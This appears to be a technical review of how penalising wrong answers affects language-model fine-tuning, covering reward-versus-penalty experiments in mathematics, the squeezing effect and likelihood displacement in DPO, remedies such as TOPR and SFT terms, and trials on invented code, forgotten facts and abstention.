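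A control experiment used random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. These raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 57.5%, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it to 57.0%. More than half of the 27.9-point gain from penalties could therefore have come from training without any information about correctness. Llama's score dropped by 5.7 points with random rewards, so its smaller gain from penalties is better evidence that the model learned from its errors.

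Qwen may behave unusually because its pretraining data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Wu and colleagues argue that this is not the main cause, because random rewards also improved Qwen's performance on a set of puzzles that it could not complete from memory. Either way, a large improvement by a Qwen model on mathematics is weak evidence that it learned anything from the training signal.

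### Adding wrong solutions to a fixed dataset

A developer can also add wrong solutions to a dataset prepared in advance. Setlur, Garg and colleagues studied this early on in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold* (2024). They started with a model fine-tuned on correct solutions written by stronger models. When they also trained it on its own correct solutions, it needed about half as many problems to reach the same accuracy. When they added its incorrect solutions as negative examples, it did as well as it would have with eight times as much correct data. If both figures have the same baseline, adding the negative examples was equivalent to having about four times as much data.

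The gain depended on judging each step separately. If a solution goes wrong in its sixth line, penalising the whole text also lowers the probability of the first five lines, which may be good. Setlur and colleagues instead estimated how much each step changed the chance of reaching the right answer, and penalised the steps that reduced it.

*Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) trains a small model in two stages on solutions from a teacher model. The first stage is SFT on the correct solutions. The second uses both correct and incorrect solutions, raising the probability of the correct ones and lowering that of the incorrect ones. This simple objective worked better than DPO and a related preference method. With 131,000 solutions, a model of 1.5 billion parameters reached 83.1% on MATH-500. Because the second stage also repeats the correct solutions, the penalties may not account for all of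 its improvement over the first.

### Imitating wrong solutions

A model might also benefit from imitating wrong solutions if they contain many good steps. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, tested this using ordinary SFT with no penalty. They had an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, solve problems from a mathematics dataset and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fine-tuned five models, some smaller and some larger than Qwen3-8B, on equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers, either separately or mixed. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

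| Solutions used for SFT | Mathematics tests | General tests | Planning and medicine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics, correct | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics, incorrect | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Mathematics, mixed | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| General, correct | 50.4 | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| General, incorrect | 54.1 | 62.2 | 58.0 |
| General, mixed | 50.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

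Training on incorrect mathematics solutions worked as well as training on correct ones for mathematics, and far better for general questions. Averaged over the five models, training on incorrect solutions gave scores 12.0 points higher on the general tests and 4.1 points higher on planning and medicine. The effect was much smaller with MMLU solutions. Models trained on incorrect ones scored 2.0 points higher on mathematics and 1.4 points higher on planning and medicine, but lower on general questions.

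One of the incorrect solutions is mostly sound, so a model that imitates it mostly practises valid reasoning. The problem is to find a car's average speed between 6 and 11 a.m. from a graph of the total distance it has driven. The solution correctly counts five hours, treats the distances as cumulative, and divides distance by time. But it reads each unit on the vertical axis as 40 miles instead of 20, so its answer is 64 miles per hour instead of 32.

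Tian and colleagues also propose a way to train on the mixed data without sorting it. Each solution's loss is multiplied by

w = α(1 − σ(βΔ))

where Δ is the amount by which its loss fell since the previous pass through the data, σ is the logistic function, and α and β are constants. With β = 12, a solution whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.50α, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23α. Training therefore concentrates on solutions that the model is slow to learn, which are more often the incorrect ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, this method improved results outside the training subject by 5.51% compared with SFT on correct solutions alone. That figure combines the effect of the wrong solutions with the effect of the weighting.

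These results seriously complicate the case for penalties, because they show that training on wrong solutions can help even without penalising them. In the experiments on rewards and penalties, a run that beats positive-only training may therefore owe part of its success to seeing a wider range of problems and reasoning. Training on incorrect solutions also kept entropy higher during mathematical reasoning, at an average of 1.01 per token, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on correct solutions. Higher entropy after training on errors therefore does not prove that the model has learned to avoid them.

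However, many of the "incorrect" solutions may have been correct. Tian and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the fault in each one. It classified 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions (71%) as grading errors, meaning that the reference answer was wrong or the program had misread a correct answer. The share was 23% for the MMLU solutions, where the benefit of imitating errors was also much smaller. Gemini's classifications may contain mistakes, but if they are roughly right, the mathematics experiment mostly compared two sets of correct solutions, and a penalty on the "incorrect" set would have fallen mostly on correct ones.

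The two sets may also have differed in difficulty, since a model fails more often on hard problems, and Tian and colleagues matched the sets in size but do not describe matching them problem by problem. Some scores also seem to reflect the format of the answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, where guessing should give about 10%. The grading program presumably failed to recognise most of the model's answers. This could also explain some of the difference between training on correct and incorrect solutions.

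The experiment also measured only accuracy, not whether the models learned to repeat the specific mistakes they imitated in training. That would matter most to a developer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour.

### On-policy data as a rival explanation

RLVR often beats SFT, but the reason may be its on-policy data instead of its penalties. The table separates these two differences.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
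|---|---|---|
| Other models or people | SFT on demonstrations | DPO on a fixed dataset |
| The model itself | Rejection sampling, RLVR with rewards only | GRPO, PPO, DAPO |

Runs within the bottom row differ only in their use of incorrect answers, and the gap in their first-attempt accuracy is often small. In Zhu and colleagues' MATH experiment, rewarding correct answers alone achieved 10.9 of GRPO's 13.1 points of improvement. Wu and colleagues found that it achieved 29.5 of 30.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. Xiong and colleagues' refined rejection sampling came within 0.2 points of GRPO. The main exception is the SynLogic puzzles, where rewards alone achieved only 23.3 of 41.1 points.

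The left column shows what on-policy data contributes without penalties. Setlur and colleagues doubled the value of their training problems by adding the model's own correct solutions. Hou and colleagues came close to RLVR's performance using SFT on many correct answers, some of which the RLVR model had generated. On-policy data, or just more varied correct data, can therefore close much of the gap between SFT and RLVR that would otherwise be attributed to penalties.

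Even within the bottom row, the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each copy of the model generates its own training data. After a few updates, the model trained on rewards alone samples a narrower range of solutions, and it then trains on those. The measured effect of penalties therefore includes their effect on which correct answers the model later finds. That effect is useful to a developer who trains on-policy, but it may be absent when the dataset is fixed.

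The source of the answers also affects how safe penalties are. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal and colleagues (2025) found through mathematical analysis and experiments on language models that on-policy updates can safely use both rewards and penalties, whereas off-policy updates work better when they rely more on rewards. A penalty that works on the model's own errors may therefore work less well on a fixed list of errors.

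### From mathematics to other unwanted behaviour

Mathematics suits these experiments because a program can check thousands of answers, and researchers can test the trained model on new problems. The results show that what a model learns from its errors can carry over to new problems. But producing a wrong number differs from inventing a function or giving dangerous advice in ways that affect how well penalties work.

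The first is the measure of success. Penalties have their clearest advantage in pass@256, which counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct. This is a sensible measure when a program can pick out a correct attempt, but with an unwanted behaviour, a single bad answer may do harm. If a model invents a function in 1% of its answers, it will almost certainly give at least one valid answer in 256 attempts, but the chance that it also invents a function at least once is about 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). A model can therefore have a high pass@256 whether its errors are frequent or rare.

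Pass@1 is more relevant, because subtracting it from one gives the average error rate. Penalties reduced the error rate on MATH from 36.8% to 24.3%, and rewards reduced it to 25.9%. Rewards did slightly better on the two smaller tests. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect penalties alone to make an unwanted behaviour much rarer than on-policy rewards alone would, but more reason to expect penalties to preserve the variety of good answers while reducing that behaviour.

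The effect of penalising errors also depends on how many different errors are possible. Unlike wrong answers in mathematics, some unwanted behaviours take only a few forms. If a model keeps calling the same plausible but nonexistent function, penalising that call removes a large share of its errors on the prompt. Invented birthdays are more like the puzzles, because there are many wrong dates and the model may not know the right one.

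Answers are also harder to check outside mathematics. A test can establish whether a function exists, but it takes judgement to decide whether advice is dangerous or a summary is misleading. Gemini reported grading faults in the data of Tian and colleagues, which suggests that labels can be unreliable even when a program compares final answers. If a good answer is mislabelled as wrong, filtering discards it, whereas a penalty trains the model to avoid it.

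Before choosing a method, a developer can sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model, as Wu and colleagues did. Penalising bad answers can shift probability towards good ones if the model already produces good ones often. If it almost never does, it probably needs correct demonstrations first.

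## How penalties go wrong, and the remedies

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.60, the right answer 0.20 and a second wrong answer 0.20. A penalty step of size 1 on the log-probability of the second wrong answer lowers that answer's probability to 0.063. But it also lowers the right answer's probability to 0.171 and raises the first wrong answer's to 0.766, so the error rate rises from 80% to 83%.

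### The squeezing effect

The penalty adds 0.60 to the logit of the most likely answer but only 0.20 to that of the right answer, because each alternative gains in proportion to its current probability. Before normalisation, the right answer's share grows by a factor of 1.22, but the sum that normalises the probabilities grows by a factor of 1.43, so the right answer's probability falls. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. In their analysis, the penalised answer always loses probability, the most likely of the others always gains, and the rest may gain or lose.

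| Answer | Before | Penalty on the second wrong answer | Penalty on the likeliest answer | DPO-type step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, likeliest | 0.600 | 0.766 | 0.452 | 0.493 |
| Right | 0.200 | 0.171 | 0.274 | 0.447 |
| Wrong, second | 0.200 | 0.063 | 0.274 | 0.060 |

For a small step, the log-probability of any unpenalised answer i changes in proportion to

pᵢ + pₙ − Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pₙ is the probability of the penalised answer and the sum runs over all answers. The sum is the chance that two sampled answers match, which is 0.44 here. The right answer loses because 0.20 + 0.20 is less than 0.44, and the likeliest answer gains because 0.60 + 0.20 is more.

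Squeezing is worst when the penalised answer was already unlikely, because pₙ then adds almost nothing in the formula. Suppose the penalised answer starts at 0.01 and the other two keep their ratio of three to one. One step lowers the right answer from 0.248 to 0.169, a loss of about a third, although eliminating the penalised answer entirely would free only 0.01. Squeezing is also worse in a model that already concentrates its probability on a few answers, because the sum is larger. Pretrained models usually do this, since only a few tokens are plausible at most points in a text.

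Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models during off-policy DPO. None of the answers they tracked became more likely, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves (from −130 to −90). The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, so the training partly reinforced whatever the model already tended to write.

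Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, found the same effect on a single question, "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 responses from a small model and used five correct ones as preferred answers and five incorrect ones as rejected answers, leaving the model's most likely response out of both groups. DPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but it also raised the probability of the response they had left out. If that response is wrong, DPO reinforces an error that isn't in its training pairs.

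This happens even though DPO also pushes up the preferred answer. In the last column of the table, the two changes cancel for every other logit, and the probability of the right answer more than doubles. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains that the changes cancel only while both answers share the same context. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", they share a context up to the first word where they differ. After that, the model predicts the rejected answer's tokens in contexts that don't occur in the preferred answer, so nothing offsets the penalty there.

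Ren tested this with a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous token. Training on random positive sequences flattened the model's predictions. Adding equally long negative sequences made the predictions more concentrated, even though the positive and negative updates had the same strength.

### When the preferred answer loses

Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

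In their simplest tests, the model read a statement and answered in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. With Gemma-2B it fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and again "yes" gained. A larger fall can be less harmful. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability went to other spellings of "Yes", such as one with a space in front.

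This happens because of how a model computes its logits. The model represents the context as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, meaning the sum of the products of matching entries. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list, which raises the logit of every token whose list points in that direction.

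A made-up example with two numbers per token shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The first number stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1), which points away from both emphasis and disagreement. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. If their probabilities started at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end at 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24. The logit gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss required, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled.

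Jian and colleagues give a condition for longer answers. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise each one. A small DPO step changes the preferred answer's probability in proportion to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The first term is the direct effect of reinforcing the preferred answer, and the second is the side effect of penalising the rejected one. The preferred answer becomes less likely when the side effect is larger. For this to happen, the two gradients must point in similar directions and the rejected answer's must be larger, because identical gradients would cancel out.

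Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure of the same kind, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, respectively. A score comparing the two sums is negative if they are unrelated, zero if they are equal, and positive if H⁻ points in the same direction as H⁺ and is longer. Researchers ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by this score and trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs. The preferred answers became less likely in groups with high scores, with larger drops at higher scores, and more likely in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these drops.

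The most worrying result in "Unintentional Unalignment" is that training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse harmful requests less often. The experiment used two chat models that already refused most such requests, and sampled two answers to each request in the SORRY-Bench collection. The preferred answer was the refusal or, when both answers were of the same type, the one a reward model rated higher. DPO on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell similarly on held-out requests.

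In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly penalised one refusal in favour of another. This made compliance more likely, just as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The models were not also being trained for a competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the decline in refusals. The reward model's choice between refusals does not explain it either, because choosing at random had much the same effect.

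DPO nevertheless improves general instruction-following in many published trials, so displacement must often be benign. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls it a critical issue for DPO and its variants. To tell whether displacement has been harmful, a developer has to examine samples from the trained model, because the training loss and even the preferred answers' probabilities don't show it.

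### Collapse on old data

A penalty on log p has no lower limit, so reducing a wrong answer's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ improves the loss as much as reducing it from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰. On a fixed dataset, such a penalty keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

Le Roux and colleagues showed the consequences with Llama 3 8B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 problems. The researchers then trained it on this fixed set, scoring correct solutions +1 and incorrect ones −1. Plain REINFORCE, which multiplies each solution's log-probability gradient by its score, worked well at first. But performance collapsed as the model diverged from the version that had written the solutions, and by the end most outputs lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer.

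PPO stayed stable but soon stopped improving. A solution no longer affects PPO's updates once its probability has moved more than 20% in the intended direction, and on a fixed dataset most solutions soon reach that point. DPO did better than both, but much worse than tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose.

TOPR trains on correct solutions as SFT does, and multiplies each penalty by

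min( p(y | x) / p_s(y | x), 1 )

where p_s is the model that wrote the solutions. Once an incorrect solution is a tenth as likely as when the model wrote it, it receives a tenth of the penalty. They prove that the resulting objective is bounded, whereas any fixed minimum weight on the penalties would leave it unbounded.

Training on the correct solutions alone was also stable, but it gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, so leaving out the penalties reduced accuracy even on a fixed dataset. TOPR did best when correct solutions made up an effective 10–20% of the training signal, and its accuracy dropped markedly when that share exceeded 50%. The effective share takes into account how heavily each solution is weighted. If half the solutions in a dataset are correct, giving them a weight of 0.3 and the incorrect ones 1.7 makes the effective share 15%.

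This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, who found that off-policy training should rely more on rewards. The taper probably accounts for much of the difference, because it removes the penalties that do the most damage. Capping the size of each update can also hide the danger. Under the default settings, which include such a cap, ordinary importance sampling, which uses the ratio without the upper limit of 1, performed as well as TOPR. With a much looser cap and 60% incorrect solutions, importance sampling raised the share of faulty outputs from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the starting model.

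### Remedies

One common remedy is to add an SFT term on the preferred answer to the DPO loss. This counteracts displacement, because the added term increases the loss when the preferred answer becomes less likely. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the fall in refusals. Jian and colleagues combine SFT with a modified form of DPO and report better reasoning accuracy than with DPO alone. But SFT rewards only the demonstrated answer, so a heavily weighted SFT term brings back the drop in variety that the penalty might have avoided.

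In the refusal experiment, removing pairs with similar answers increased refusals more than adding the SFT term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The adjustment matters because the plain score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers refused or both complied, which a developer could find from the labels without computing any score. However, the filter had to discard most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but keeping more made refusals fall again. DPO on a separate set of answers, written by many different models and labelled by people, caused no displacement, which suggests that the problem lay in the pairs rather than in the task.

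Sampling on-policy helps against squeezing, since a model seldom assigns very low probability to the errors it samples. It does not protect against displacement between similar answers. In the refusal experiment, the models had written both answers in every pair, and most pairs contained two refusals because the models already refused so often. Fresh samples would have helped only partly, because a model that tends to refuse will keep producing pairs of refusals until the developer stops pairing similar answers.

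Several methods limit the penalty instead, as TOPR does. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), already has this property. When the penalised answer starts at 0.01 in the opening example, one unlikelihood step lowers the right answer only from 0.2475 to 0.2466. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, add a similar brake to DPO for models that process images as well as text. They multiply the rejected answer's term by

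w = σ( (ℓ − ℓ₀) / τ )

where ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token, ℓ₀ is a chosen threshold and τ sets how sharply the weight changes. With a threshold of −3 and τ = 0.5, a rejected answer averaging −1 keeps 98% of its weight and one averaging −5 keeps 2%.

On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% both before training and after ordinary DPO. SFT raised the score to 86.2%, and the weighted method raised it to 89.6%. On this test, SFT, which uses no penalty, did better than the unrestrained penalty but worse than the restrained one. The full method also modifies the SFT stage, so the weight may not account for all of the gain, though Zhang and colleagues attribute most of it to the weight.

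Three methods from 2026 change other parts of the DPO loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push on the rejected answer, depending on the current probabilities of both answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the measure of distance from the reference model on which the loss is based. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term to keep the total probability of the two answers close to its original value. DPO gave the two library models the same loss, but this term would favour the one with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10 over the one with 0.20 and 0.04, because its total of 0.60 is closer than 0.24 to the original 0.65.

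The least intuitive remedy is to train on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. Ren and Sutherland did this with SFT, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO began to penalise them. Before DPO, their model was slightly worse than one trained on preferred answers alone, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, these win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

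The rejected answers in that experiment were often reasonable but less liked. Teaching a model to invent functions or give dangerous advice so that DPO can remove the habit more smoothly is riskier, because if the later penalties do not generalise fully, the developer will have spread the behaviour. For errors that the model already makes, on-policy samples avoid this risk and provide negative examples that the model is already likely to produce.

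### When in training penalties help

All these remedies rest on the assumption that a penalty is equally useful throughout training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* by splitting the loss into a part that raises probabilities and a part that lowers them. They collected answers from the fully trained model, then calculated at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the next update would make those answers more or less likely.

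On prompts similar to the training data, most of DPO's effect came from raising the preferred answers. On prompts from another dataset, raising the preferred answers moved the model towards its final behaviour early in training, while the penalties moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. This pattern appeared in two families of models, and it suggests that penalties contribute to generalisation mainly late in training.

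A model can move towards its final answers without improving, since those answers might be poor. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed each part during the phase when it opposed this movement. Both removals lowered the model's win rate, so the early penalties were useful even though they opposed the movement. Wang and colleagues interpret these penalties as a restraint on the preferred answers.

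In PPO and GRPO, the penalties pushed against the model's final behaviour throughout training. This fits the finding that penalties preserve variety, while rewards concentrate the model on what has worked.

Wang and colleagues then varied the strength of the penalties over time. Their version of DPO multiplies the part for preferred answers by 2(1 − λ) and the penalty part by 2λ, where λ rises during training, so that emphasis moves gradually from preferred answers to penalties. It outperformed ordinary DPO on every model they tested, and similar schedules improved PPO and GRPO. This seems to conflict with the finding that removing penalties early does harm, because the schedule also starts with weak penalties. However, it doubles the weight of the part it favours and shifts gradually, which may explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that penalties can be weaker early in training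 than later, but should not be switched off early.

### Near-misses and similar pairs

In earlier experiments, models learned more from near-misses than from obviously wrong answers. But near-misses resemble the right answer, and pairs of similar answers cause the most displacement. The recommended filtering of similar pairs might therefore remove the most informative negative examples.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained on pairs of similarly rated answers without penalising the lower-rated one. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rated each answer, and called a pair difficult when its two ratings were close. DPO did worse on difficult pairs than on easy ones, so they used DPO for the easy pairs, followed by SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 most difficult pairs. On AlpacaEval, a test of following general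 instructions, a Llama-3-8B model trained this way had a win rate of 14.4% against a fixed opponent, after correcting for answer length, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs.

On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the combined method did worse than DPO, winning 16.6% of comparisons while DPO won 20.4%. Its advantage on AlpacaEval depended on using SFT sparingly. Moving about 18,700 pairs from DPO to SFT lowered the AlpacaEval figure to 6.5%, and moving about 30,700 lowered it to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training. Many moderately difficult pairs were evidently more useful with a penalty than without one.

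More importantly, two answers with close ratings are usually of about the same quality, so there may be no boundary between valid and invalid answers separating them, unlike a near-miss and its correction. The same is true of two refusals. Penalising one of them teaches the model nothing about when to refuse and when to comply, and it makes an answer the developer wants less likely. Much of the evidence against similar pairs therefore comes from cases in which the rejected answer was acceptable.

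Pairing an invented function call with a valid one is different, because the small change between them is what the model needs to learn. A paired training step acts on the difference between two answers and cancels what they share. The step can teach the model to tell valid calls from invented ones if the model represents that difference as one of validity. If it represents the difference as something else, like emphasis in the "No" and "Never" example, the step changes that instead, and the probability taken from the penalised answer may go to a bad answer.

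Displacement depends on how similar two answers are inside the model. Similar wording alone is not enough to cause it, since the number of edits between two answers did not predict it. The multiple-choice experiment of Hamdan and Yuret suggests that a pretrained model often distinguishes near-misses from right answers internally, even when it gives them similar probabilities. For those near-misses, a penalty could be both informative and fairly safe. A penalty is informative but risky for near-misses that the model hardly distinguishes from right answers internally, which are also the ones where correction is most needed. These may require more correct examples, or a clearer prompt that states the relevant fact, before a penalty is applied.

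The remedies also select different examples. Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty on wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability, to avoid squeezing. Razin and colleagues keep pairs that the model represents differently, to avoid displacement. The two criteria can be combined to favour errors that the model makes but represents differently from the right answer. Computing both scores takes little more than running the model once over the dataset. However, none of these experiments sorted true near-misses by CHES score and measured how often the trained model produced new ones, so it is unknown how many useful negative examples such a filter would discard.

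## Trials on invented facts, faulty code and unsafe answers

A developer who wants to remove a particular behaviour needs trials on that behaviour. Published trials do not favour a single method. Training on correct examples alone worked as well as the best penalty at reducing invented code, but a penalty needed far fewer examples than demonstrations did to reduce harmful replies.

### Invented code

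*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* tests small models that complete code in an editor. The model is given the code before and after a gap and has to fill it. Each of about 100,000 training examples pairs the line a developer wrote with a near-miss that contains an invented name. SFT trains on the developer's line alone, while DPO and ORPO also penalise the near-miss. The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps in seven programming languages. The table gives the percentage of gaps that the 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder filled with exactly the original code, on Delulu and two broader tests.

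| Training | 7B, Delulu | 3B, Delulu | 7B, library calls | 3B, multi-line gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 27.1 |
| SFT | 61.7 | 58.7 | 72.6 | 11.0 |
| ORPO | 62.4 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 9.3 |
| DPO | 24.2 | 13.3 | 38.1 | 19.5 |

The larger model gained 18.8 points on Delulu from fine-tuning on correct code alone. ORPO, which adds a penalty to the SFT loss, added only 0.7 points more, or about 14 gaps.

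About six points of the gain come from learning where to stop. The untrained model often wrote the right line and then kept going, which counts as a failure. When the researchers cut every output to the length of the developer's code, the untrained model's score rose to 48.8%, while the SFT model's score hardly changed. Exact matching also counts a valid call as wrong if it differs from the developer's, so the scores do not measure how often a model invents a function.

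Outputs that run past the gap, the cause given in the paper, cannot fully explain DPO's collapse, because cutting them to length raised its score on Delulu only to 25.8%. Another plausible cause is likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the correct answer as well as the incorrect one. The two answers in a pair often differ in a single name, which makes this more likely, and ORPO's SFT term would counteract it.

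SFT improved the larger model on all eight other tests, but it made the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model worse at filling gaps that span several lines. The smaller model solved 32 of 118 such problems before training and 13 afterwards. Most of the training answers were one line long, and the model apparently learned to keep its answers short. ORPO caused the same problem, so the cause is the choice of correct examples, not the lack of a penalty.

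The larger model also needed a lot of data. With 5,000 examples its score on Delulu fell to 18.7%, and with 20,000 it was 26.9%, both far below the untrained model's. With 50,000 its score matched the one from the full dataset. At the smallest size, the near-misses helped the researchers choose which correct lines to train on. They used three other models to judge each near-miss. SFT on 5,000 lines whose near-misses were easy to spot gave 32.7%, and SFT on 5,000 whose near-misses were accepted as correct by most of the judges gave 37.7%.

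### True answers that cause errors

In the code trial, the text around the gap usually shows which names exist, but a question about an obscure fact gives the model no such clue. Training on the true answer can then make the model less accurate on other facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, all with true answers. They tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

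The model appears to forget mainly because similar names interfere with each other. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random strings replaced the names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Shared weights would produce this pattern.

The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose is self-distillation, which adds a second term to the SFT loss:

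L = L(SFT) + λ Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

Here p is the model being trained and q is a frozen copy, saved after one pass through the known facts. The sum runs over all tokens y at each position and grows as p moves away from q. The constant λ sets the weight of this term and was 1 in the experiments. With λ at 1, and if we ignore a temperature setting that sharpens both distributions, the combined loss drives the model towards the average of the demonstrated answer and the copy's distribution. If the copy in the library example still has the original probabilities, the targets are 0.70 for the demonstrated call, 0.125 each for the second valid call and the invented one, and 0.05 for nonsense. Self-distillation therefore limits how far the model moves but does not teach it which alternatives are valid.

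With this term, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary SFT. The result also held when training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. SFT lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7 points, and a judge model preferred the self-distilled model's answers slightly more often. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, limited the fall to 0.9 points, but in the first experiment a model trained this way learned only 1% of the new facts.

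None of these remedies uses wrong answers. They prevent SFT from introducing errors, which is a different task from removing errors the model already makes.

### Demonstrating "I don't know"

A developer can teach the model to abstain when it does not know the answer, instead of teaching it new facts. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines success as a model that still answers the questions it got right before training and abstains on those it got wrong.

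R-Tuning uses SFT for this purpose. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a version in which each training target contains the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the starting model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. *KARL* (2026) describes a version that replaces the answers to uncertain questions with "I don't know". Given the results on new facts, the second version looks safer, because the first still trains the model on answers it does not know.

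TruthRL uses reinforcement learning. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention some value r between them. If the model would be right with probability p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining pays whenever

p < (1 + r)/2

With r = 0, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. With r = 0.5, the threshold rises to 75%.

GRPO reinforces responses that score above the average for their question, so it can encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easier ones. Suppose r is 0 and the model responds to a hard question ten times, with one correct answer, six wrong ones and three abstentions. The average score is −0.5, so the abstentions become more likely. On an easier question with seven correct answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is 0.6, so the abstentions become less likely, as does the wrong answer.

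SFT has no such correction, because its labels depend on what the starting model knew. *KARL* argues that SFT methods memorise patterns of refusal instead of learning the boundary between what the model knows and what it doesn't, and that they often lead models to refuse questions they could answer and to generalise poorly to new subjects. This is a fair concern, though R-Tuning's data include known questions with confident answers as well as unknown ones.

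Reinforcement learning has the opposite weakness, because it can reward an abstention only if the model produces one. SFT on examples of abstention can teach the model to abstain first. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this with a 3-billion-parameter model, then trains it with GRPO. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Supervised training beforehand, if applied carefully, could help models abstain in more of the cases where they should.

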